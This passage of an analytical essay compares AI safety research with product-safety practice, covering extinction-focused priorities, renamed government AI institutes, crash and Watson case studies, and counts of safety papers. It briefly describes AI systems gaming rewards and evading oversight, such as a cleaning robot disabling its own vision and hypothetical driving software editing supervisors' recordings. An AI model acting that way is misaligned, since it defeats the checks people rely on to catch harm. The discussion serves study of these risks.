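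A better defense of this premise rests on incentives rather than headcounts. A company that injures its users can lose customers and be sued, which gives it some reason to be careful. No court would be left to award damages after an extinction, so the threat of damages can't deter a company from risking extinction. This is a good reason for donors and governments to fund work on extinction, but it assumes that customers and courts will protect ordinary users.

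The last premise is that safety work has to come before the first disaster. Drug trials are a precedent in product safety, but they test the actual drug. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. If a researcher proposes a way to control a machine far cleverer than any human, it is hard to tell whether the method would work.

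Researchers try to get around this with proxy tests. One method, called sandwiching, tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do but less than an expert. For instance, a layperson might use a new supervision technique to get a safe withdrawal schedule from a chatbot that knows more pharmacology than she does. A pharmacist then checks the schedule. If the schedules are consistently safe, the technique has some promise for cases where no human expert could check the answer.

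The technique shows some promise, though it is unproven because it may work on AI systems below a pharmacist's level and fail on those above it. But the example also makes the choice between present and future harms look less stark, since the woman stopping her sedative could have used the technique.

Together, these premises justify having a good number of people work only on catastrophe, but they don't justify treating other harms as a distraction. Some alignment researchers compare work on algorithmic harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, but nobody knows that a catastrophe is coming. If the chance of one is one in ten, some people should still work on reducing other harms.

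### From extinction to security

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some researchers were angry that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harms the industry was already causing.

Two months later the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

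Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, with a remit that was broad at first. According to The Independent, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones.

By February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, the institute's remit no longer included bias. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defense ministry's scientists. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In his statement in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he described security as what its staff had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, although Sunak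 may have promised a broader institute than the staff ever tried to build.

The UK government told a parliamentary committee in a letter that Kyle's department would deal with bias through other programs, and that the institute should still consider dangers from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was unconvinced and said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

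The United States went further. On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had limited innovators for too long. The center's tests of AI capabilities would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also told the center to compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for backdoors in the foreign ones, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

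The list of tasks doesn't mention bias, consumer injuries or loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also fits badly with the idea that researchers must act before a danger is evident. So the American version of the security framing excluded part of the case for worrying about extinction, along with the ordinary harms that this case had already pushed aside. Only the concern about attackers survived in both countries, probably because governments already have ministries and agencies to deal with them.

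People disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Both readings have some merit. The old institute had already set up a task force on national-security testing, which NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, says had grown to more than 10 agencies by May 2026. The testing continued, and the center has since signed agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But an institute for AI safety could at least have argued that dangerous medical answers were its responsibility, which is much harder for a center with this list of tasks.

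The center has since been renamed again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That is presumably why NIST now presents almost the same remit under the title *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is asking for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which usually means how much a model helps someone do something they couldn't have done without it. The woman with the sedative had a different problem, since her chatbot gave her plenty of help but the help was bad and hurt her.

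### Three ideas of what the field is

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI safety researchers often run their field in a way that doesn't match their definition of it. Many researchers give some version of what the two call the Safety Conception, which counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. By that definition, work on bias, privacy and misinformation belongs to the field as much as work on extinction does.

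Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, many researchers follow the Catastrophic Conception, which holds that the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. The AI Alignment Forum's welcome page, for instance, says that misaligned AI may be "the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". Other researchers follow the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. On this view, a project counts as AI safety only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. Their evidence consists mostly of definitions and mission statements, so it shows that these narrower ideas are common among prominent people and groups, but not how much research follows them.

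They then ask which conception would be best to adopt, judging each by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common and whether it helps reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception is a poor explanation of what they share, because most technical work isn't specifically about catastrophe. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. The Engineering Conception would exclude Bostrom's paperclip argument, because it is philosophy, not engineering.

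Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities and compare how much harm each would prevent. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out some useful projects without looking at them. Work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority in the first community, they reply to those who worry that it would lose out. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't.

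Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field persuasively, but their comparison is too easy because it sets a community that ranks every project correctly against one that ignores some projects. Real funders make mistakes and tend to favor results they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that work on existing systems is easier to assess, so funders in a broader field might favor that work and neglect the worst dangers. A funder could guard against this by reserving part of its budget for work on catastrophic risks, without excluding other work from the definition of safety.

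Only the Safety Conception covers most of the product safety tradition. The Catastrophic Conception leaves out nearly all of it. The Engineering Conception would include Haddon's matrix and NHTSA's crash tests but not the duty in *Larsen* or the law of recalls. Even the Safety Conception leaves some of the tradition out, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat justice for people who have been harmed as a separate goal. Research on whether lawsuits make companies more careful would count as AI safety, but research on how to compensate the woman for her seizure would not. The field would include Traynor's first reason for strict liability, that makers can guard against hazards, but not his second, that they can spread the cost of an injury.

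Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### A field outside the universities

The publication Transformer describes the AI safety community as unusually closed. Funders, nonprofit researchers and company staff often work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some live together or date one another. Even people acting in good faith can mistake agreement among friends for evidence. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing internally, keep rediscovering existing methods. Other critics worry that researchers who look for scheming in AI models will see what they hope or fear to see, as scientists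 who tried to teach apes language did half a century ago.

Researchers inside companies have a different problem. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewing papers before publication and commenting mostly on how a result would look. Another former researcher there said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about AI's benefits than for those about its downsides. Nader had made a similar complaint about the "traffic safety establishment".

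The field's members can fairly answer that universities didn't want them. Universities also couldn't afford to train a leading model, which took more than 100,000 specialized chips in 2025. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and the models it describes may be out of date by then. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. A post on the Alignment Forum, by contrast, can get detailed criticism within days.

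This is a good defense of publishing quickly and of having left the universities, but it doesn't explain why the people who comment on the work should so often be the author's friends and colleagues. More peer review by computer scientists wouldn't fully solve that, because they are no more likely than anyone else to notice that a ten-day withdrawal schedule is dangerous. A pharmacist would notice at once, and an injury epidemiologist would know how to find out how many people had been given such a schedule.

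## Whether an AI accident is a departure from intent or a defect

Not everyone in AI safety started from extinction. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that talk of superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation, and that researchers should usually begin with practical problems in the machine learning of the day. They called the harms they had in mind accidents. On their definition, an accident happens when a designer has some objective or task in mind, but the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". They listed five problems that can lead to one, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

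- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check everything the robot throws away, so it has to learn from a few checks that a stray phone isn't rubbish.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
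- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous in a factory.

In each case, the robot has gone wrong because it did something its designer didn't want. But a products lawyer can call a product defective even if it works exactly as intended, as with the steering shaft in Larsen's Corvair.

The two standards often give the same result, since General Motors didn't mean to hurt Larsen either. They differ when a company can foresee the harm. Suppose testers tell a chatbot company that one in a thousand of its withdrawal schedules is dangerously fast, and the company releases the chatbot anyway. A resulting seizure would be no surprise, so it isn't clearly an accident in the 2016 sense, but it would make a strong product liability case.

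Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, matched three of the five problems to real events: safe exploration to two fatal car crashes, side effects to a privacy lawsuit against Netflix, and scalable oversight to IBM's Watson. The exercise can show whether the definitions direct attention to the right causes, but it can't show how common such failures are, because they chose cases that seemed to fit the definitions.

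The Netflix case is the simplest. The company exposed customers' viewing records through a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued. In the 2016 paper, a side effect is mainly something an AI agent does to its surroundings, like breaking the vase. But people at Netflix, not the recommendation system, exposed the records, and the company stood to gain. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the taxonomy assumes a designer who means well.

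### The crash at Williston

On May 7, 2016, a man was driving a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the highway in front of him. The car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour, killing him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, found no mechanical fault. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

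The car neither braked nor sounded a warning, because Tesla hadn't designed it to recognize traffic crossing its path. Tesla advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access highways, and the crash wasn't on one. The car's software could use satellite positioning and map data to tell what kind of road it was on, but even after the crash, drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

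The board concluded that the truck driver had failed to yield and that the Tesla driver wasn't paying attention because he relied too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop watching the road for long stretches and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

NHTSA investigated the same crash but found no defect, and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. It closed its inquiry in January 2017. It seems product regulators can also slip into judging a machine by its maker's intentions. In 2019 another Tesla drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. This time NTSB investigators listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to suitable conditions among the contributing factors. NHTSA didn't get Tesla to recall its cars over Autopilot's weak checks on drivers until 2023.

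Raji and Dobbe treat the Williston crash as a problem of safe exploration, because Tesla trains new models on data from customers' cars, in effect testing its products on the public. They point out that the safety mechanism technically worked, since the driver could override Autopilot at any moment, but he wasn't ready to do so.

Safe exploration is a loose fit, though, because the car wasn't trying anything new. Distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe didn't test, seems closer, since the driver was using Autopilot on a road it wasn't meant for. But researchers who study distributional shift mostly want a machine to recognize unfamiliar conditions and cope with them. Tesla's software could already recognize the road, and the company had chosen not to stop drivers from using Autopilot there.

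### The crash at Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. The failure was one of design as well as recognition, because Uber's engineers hadn't designed the software to account for jaywalkers, although Uber's training for its human operators covered them.

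With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert during that second. After the delay, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the crash, not if it would just make the crash less severe. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

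The sensors in Uber's self-driving system hadn't broken, and its braking followed the specification. Uber had removed other protections, usually for a reason that made some sense at the time. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and later tests suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, it had stopped sending a second employee in each car because a new tablet made note-taking easier. Uber also had no safety division, and its supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators.

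The board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and traced several contributing factors to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe overstate this finding when they write that the board named the safety culture as the official cause, but their broader point holds. A researcher following the 2016 list would work on the recognition software, which is hard to perfect. After the crash, Uber made several simpler changes. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on, put the second employee back in the car, and installed a camera system that alerts operators when they look away for several seconds.

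The investigators also drew on decades of automation research showing that people are very bad at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and tend to get worse at it as the machine improves. Making the software more reliable may therefore weaken the human check on it.

### Watson for Oncology

The medical tool that Raji and Dobbe discuss was a project at MD Anderson, a Houston cancer hospital that spent $62 million on it and never used it on patients. IBM says that project was separate from Watson for Oncology, which it sold to hospitals around the world. Watson for Oncology is the better test because doctors used it to help choose treatments.

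Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* describes how doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, taught Watson which treatments they preferred. One of them called the result "a very unapologetic bias". The medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that contained much harsher criticism. Its article *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that only one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients (635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer). For a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson recommended a drug whose label warns of fatal hemorrhage.

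Memorial Sloan Kettering believed this recommendation came up in testing, not with a real patient, and the documents mention no harm to anyone. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the account was "not an accurate or timely representation".

Scalable oversight explains part of this. Doctors ultimately want to know whether patients live longer, but that takes years to find out, so agreement with experts is a tempting substitute. Most studies of Watson measured this agreement, which ranged from about 33% in a Danish study to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that patients did better.

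IBM could have run a proper trial, however, and the documents give a commercial reason for avoiding one. The deputy health chief of IBM's Watson division warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best", because the company was already selling the product. Meanwhile, IBM executives told customers that the advice was based on real patients' data. The system largely did what its trainers wanted, but IBM sold it without good evidence that it helped patients and misdescribed how it worked. A lawyer could call this a failure to warn or a deceptive claim, but it is not one of the five problems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed in 2016.

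### Products that don't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, see Watson as part of a wider pattern. "Deployed AI systems often do not work," they write, and they complain that even critics of AI tend to assume AI works. They started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures into four groups.

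| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The available data can't support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | The design is bad, the work is careless, or a safety feature is missing | A smoke alarm that people could turn off by accident with a wave |
| Failures after release | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its makers didn't plan for | A search engine that answered a question about what to do in a seizure with what *not* to do |
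| Communication failures | The seller exaggerates or misdescribes the product | An "AI" bookkeeping service in which accountants did most of the work by hand |

The 2016 list covers some of the engineering failures and failures after release, but it omits tasks that no system could do and false sales claims. Raji and colleagues also conclude that people have to weigh a product's benefits against its harms if it works, but that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market, a position that would appeal to a products lawyer.

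Like the AI Incident Database, this collection can't show how often AI fails. The claim that AI often doesn't work is plainly out of date for the leading models in 2026. Raji and colleagues also called worries about losing control of AI "extremely premature", a judgment that looks weaker since the Hugging Face break-in.

Other parts of the argument don't depend on how capable the models are. A better model still can't read criminality in a face, because the information isn't there. A company can exaggerate what even a good product does. And landlords and state agencies don't have to buy a leading model. Michigan once used software that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and an agency could still buy something equally bad.

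Chatbots raise a different problem because they work well enough for people to rely on them. If a chatbot's withdrawal schedules were wrong half the time, few people would trust it enough to get hurt. Users may also check the answers less as the answers improve, much as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. But chatbots are useful, so courts still have to weigh their benefits against their harms.

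### Safety as a property of the whole system

System safety, a branch of engineering, has dealt with software-controlled systems for decades. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, which can happen even if every part works. An investigator starts with the harm, identifies the constraints that should have prevented it, and asks who or what was supposed to enforce them. In Tempe, the main constraint was that the car must not drive into anyone. Uber's software, the Volvo's emergency braking, the operator, a second employee, the supervisors and the state of Arizona could all have helped to enforce it, but on the night of the crash each was weak or missing.

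Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses these ideas to criticize the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The report's experts defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, which Dobbe says confuses safety with reliability. Accurate facial recognition is reliable, but it can be unsafe in the hands of people who want to persecute a minority. Airlines can operate safely with unreliable weather forecasts because pilots know how to respond when a forecast is wrong. Similarly, a chatbot that sometimes drafts a bad withdrawal schedule might be safe enough if a pharmacist had to approve every schedule, while a much more accurate chatbot with no pharmacist might not be.

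Dobbe also objects to the report's use of "unintended harm" for malfunctions. Users may not foresee a malfunction, but developers can once they know how their system tends to fail. Calling the harm unintended then shifts responsibility to the people least able to prevent it. The court in *Larsen* reasoned similarly that carmakers could foresee collisions even though they didn't intend them.

But Dobbe also argues that product standards concentrate on technical measures and will never be enough by themselves. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can say whether software is safe without knowing where people will use it, and suggests simpler, specialized systems for many safety-critical settings. That advice is useful to a hospital choosing a tool, but less useful to the woman with the sedative, who already has a general-purpose chatbot on her phone. The chatbot's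 developer can't redesign her doctor's office, but it can predict fairly well what she might ask.

### Systems with goals of their own

Alignment researchers have good reason to keep talking about intent, because some AI systems pursue goals. No machine in the cases above worked against its own safeguards. Uber's software had no goal that depended on whether the operator watched the road. The imaginary cleaning robot, however, disables its vision and so defeats the check that people rely on. Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to matter more as agents became more sophisticated and autonomous. They also noted that systems acting directly on the world can do harm that people can't necessarily correct.

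Suppose Uber's self-driving software had learned that it scored better when supervisors saw no dangerous driving, and that it could edit the recordings. More cameras wouldn't have helped. To protect the public, engineers would have needed to know the system's goal to predict which safeguard it would try to evade. Product law has no close precedent for this, because no car or bottle has ever tried to evade a safeguard.

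System safety offers a partial precedent, because its engineers have always had to deal with people, who also have their own goals. Uber's operator broke the company's rule against using a phone, and Uber responded by adding cameras that check where operators are looking. But she was one person with ordinary abilities, and she wasn't trying to defeat the new cameras. An AI agent might get around a safeguard in ways no engineer had thought of.

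All this is a good argument for asking what an AI system was trying to do, but a much weaker one for defining an accident by what the system's designer wanted, as Amodei and colleagues did. If a company trains an agent with a reward that is easy to exploit, researchers need the idea of reward hacking to explain the harm that follows. A regulator can accept that explanation and still call the agent defective, because a careful company would have expected the agent to exploit the reward.

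## Why harms to users received little research attention

Several teams have counted papers on AI safety, which helps us check whether researchers did neglect harms to users. Two of the best counts seem to contradict each other.

### What the counts show

Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness", and had a language model discard papers that weren't about making AI safer or more reliable, which left 1,178. The model put each of these into one of eight categories,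 such as alignment, ethics and bias, or risks after release.

Research on alignment and testing grew fastest. In every year, the companies published little on risks that arise after release, and by the end of the period they had largely left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Most of the testing research also concerned models that nobody was using yet. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate how many of the testing papers dealt substantively with products in use, and the estimates were only about 15 to 35%.

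In a separate keyword search, only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters in deployment. Those percentages are of all their generative AI papers, not just the safety papers. The counts below credit each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

| Area | Some of the search words | University papers | Company papers |
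|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician, health insurance | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | misinformation, spam, phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, factual error, coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Behavior | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive, reward-hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Commerce | marketing, hiring, advertisements | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure | audits, model cards, testing standards | 15 | 7 |
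| Copyright | copyright law, dataset licensing | 3 | 2 |

The 4% and 6% are rough because the search could miss relevant papers and count irrelevant ones. Its search terms didn't cover suicide, self-harm, mental health or children, and it could easily miss a study of chatbots' advice on sedatives if the abstract didn't mention a hospital or a clinician. It would, however, count a paper on predicting share prices. The row on behavior is more informative, because about 22 of some 5,100 papers in five years were on flattery, persuasion, addictive design and reward hacking combined. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. Their sample ended a month before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

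Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion, finding a great deal of work on concrete problems in existing systems. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, because they doubted the common idea that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system goes wrong because some of its data are mislabeled, corrupted or unusual. The few papers on extinction fell into the least common type.

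Both findings can be right, because a paper can be about a present-day system without being about anyone who uses it. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train an image classifier when a tenth of the training photos are mislabeled. The method might well make some product safer, but the researcher doesn't need to know who uses the classifier or whether it has hurt anyone.

The review's rules also excluded most research on injured users. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out papers whose results applied to only one application, which would exclude a study of how chatbots advise people to stop taking sedatives. They searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align". Because "robust" is a standard term in statistics, it brings in a lot of work on noisy data. Their search ended on November 1, 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, when few studies of its users could have passed peer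 review.

A newer and more relevant count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Only 11.3% had even one sentence in the abstract that mentioned harm to any people or social groups. About 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. The share that mentioned harm barely changed as the number of safety papers grew from 34 a year to 1,282.

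Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in AI companies' policies. They put most work on social bias in a separate ethics class and general work on reliability in another, so the 11.3% partly reflects their definition. A paper on reducing false medical answers might not have counted as safety. Even among the ethics papers, though, only 10.5% were studies of people. Until about 2025, people who called their work AI safety seem to have rarely studied injured users.

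Harms to users have started to receive more research attention. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports of real cases, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, and *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. All three appeared between September and November 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

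### Leaving product safety to the companies

Many donors to AI safety come from effective altruism, and effective altruists prefer neglected problems, meaning ones that few other people are paying to solve. Chatbot safety can look far from neglected, because a company has to make its chatbot reasonably safe to sell it. A donor who pays for that work is then mostly saving the company money. On this argument, donors should fund research that no company has a commercial reason to do.

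Some people in the field go further and argue that safer chatbots attract more customers, whose money helps pay for the more powerful systems that donors fear. Similarly, if charities feared future rogue self-driving cars and funded research to make today's self-driving cars safer, the research would be worthwhile, but it might mainly put more self-driving cars on the road sooner.

Companies do fix some faults without help from donors. Accuracy is the only area in the table where they published nearly as many papers as the universities, although they published less than half as many overall. Customers notice false answers and complain about them. Offensive content also gets a lot of attention. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) held ten interviews with representatives of AI developers. One said that sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets "very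 intensive evaluation", and another explained that companies worry about their reputations.

But the interviews also suggest where the commercial incentive stops. One developer said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". People share screenshots of a chatbot's hate speech. But if the woman stopping her sedative has a seizure, her doctor may well blame the withdrawal without asking where she got the schedule, and then the company never hears about it, loses no customers and pays no damages. Sometimes the incentive even favors harmful behavior, since users in OpenAI's small trial liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

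Carmakers also had a commercial reason to protect their customers before 1966, but General Motors still sold the Corvair with a rigid steering shaft. Buyers can reward a company for safety only if they can tell how safe its products are. So the argument from neglectedness works for faults that customers notice and blame on the company, but much less well for faults that take time to appear, such as those in a schedule that looks sensible for the first eight days.

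It is also hard to show that the neglectedness argument determined what researchers worked on. Silva and Oduro counted 398 safety papers on alignment training and 422 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies have an obvious reason to pay for much of that work too, and some people who make the neglectedness argument complain that charitable money already goes to it. Universities and government agencies presumably don't choose topics by how neglected they are.

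A simpler reason may be that red-teaming gave researchers much more practice at imagining a user who wants to hurt somebody else than one who asks an ordinary question and follows the answer. In more than a fifth of the safety papers, researchers designed attacks on AI systems, and the user in that kind of research is normally the attacker.

### What outsiders can see

NHTSA's staff read tens of thousands of drivers' complaints a year and get regular data from carmakers on deaths and injuries. Independent researchers have no comparable data on chatbots. Strauss and colleagues point out that AI companies hold the conversation records, safety incident reports and internal test results. Outsiders mostly work with cases that reach the press, or with old or limited collections of chats.

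*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations in which a chatbot seemed to feed a person's delusions. To obtain them, the researchers had to find people willing to come forward, through channels that reached only a small part of the public. They suggest that companies share anonymized records of harmful conversations with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Including these cases would resemble aviation's practice of studying incidents as well as accidents.

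Without such records, nobody outside the companies can calculate how often chatbots hurt people. The 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* could be nearly every case or a tiny fraction. People who report their experiences probably also differ from those who don't. For example, they may have been hurt more seriously or be more willing to blame the chatbot.

However, researchers can learn a lot about hazards without any of this. *SAFE-Teen* ran 32,555 simulated conversations through the access that companies sell to software developers. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks, or 24.9% when their instructions told them to expect a teenage user. Without those instructions, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager objected to an answer. This resembles the version of the sedative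 case in which the woman says she can't bear another month and the chatbot gives in. Because the teenagers were simulated, the test can't show how many real ones come to harm, but researchers could have run a smaller test of this kind in 2023.

Missing data therefore helps explain why nobody has a reliable injury rate. It is a much weaker explanation for why so few people looked for dangerous answers, and it doesn't explain why the companies' own researchers published so little, since they had the records.

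### Why companies keep quiet

If a company's researchers publish a finding that one in a thousand of its chatbot's drug withdrawal schedules is dangerously fast, an injured user's lawyer can quote it in court. Strauss and colleagues call companies' secrecy about such data an "economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". Products liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers, because a court will ask what a reasonable maker would have known, but also a reason to keep the results to itself. Strauss and colleagues suggest protecting companies from some liability when they share data with researchers. This would reduce the incentive for secrecy, but might also weaken the pressure on companies to fix the dangers that are found.

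A company can also give a false impression without publishing anything untrue. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) compares AI companies to tobacco companies, whose published research made smoking look much less harmful than independent research did. A company can publish studies of its product's benefits and leave out the harms, or announce a safeguard that worked without mentioning any that failed. Readers of such an announcement can't tell how many safeguards the company tried.

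Reuel and colleagues tried to measure how much companies disclose about seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental damage. They scored reports from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how they chose the reports. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these impacts, but they included developers' release reports even when those evaluated none of them. The seven kinds don't include injuries from bad advice.

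Changes in reporting over time are better evidence, because a company that had once published tests for bias clearly knew how to do them. Meta described its tests in some detail for its early language models but only vaguely for the latest one in the sample. Google's and Anthropic's reporting also declined. One developer said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay".

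Some of the earliest research on sycophancy, however, came from Anthropic. According to Strauss and colleagues, it found that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and that training models on people's preferences therefore probably makes them more sycophantic. This was awkward for an AI company to publish because it implicated a training method that Anthropic and its competitors all used. OpenAI's explanations of what went wrong with GPT-4o were also fairly candid. But both companies treated sycophancy mainly as a fault in the model's behavior and didn't count the people it had hurt.

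Fear of lawsuits does not seem to be the main reason for the gap, because universities should then have filled it, and Strauss and colleagues' figures suggest that they did so only in part. Excluding accuracy, the areas in the table make up about 3% of the companies' papers and 5% of the universities' papers. Behavior makes up about 0.4% of both. Company secrecy matters, but something else must have kept university researchers from studying flattery and addiction.

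Funding from the AI industry, which supports a good deal of university research, might explain why harms to users received little attention. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* discloses that two of its authors have mental health funding from OpenAI for other work, and states that OpenAI had no role in the study. It is hard to argue that the funding stopped these two from studying harm, since they studied it in this paper.

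### Who was missing from the field

Few people in AI safety had medical training like William Haddon's. In Silva and Oduro's count, 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and more than a third examined the inside of a model.

These methods can show how often a chatbot writes a dangerous withdrawal schedule, but not how many users follow it or get hurt. A psychologist would know how to study whether people follow the advice, and an epidemiologist would know how to measure how often it injures them, but most machine learning researchers would not know how to do either.

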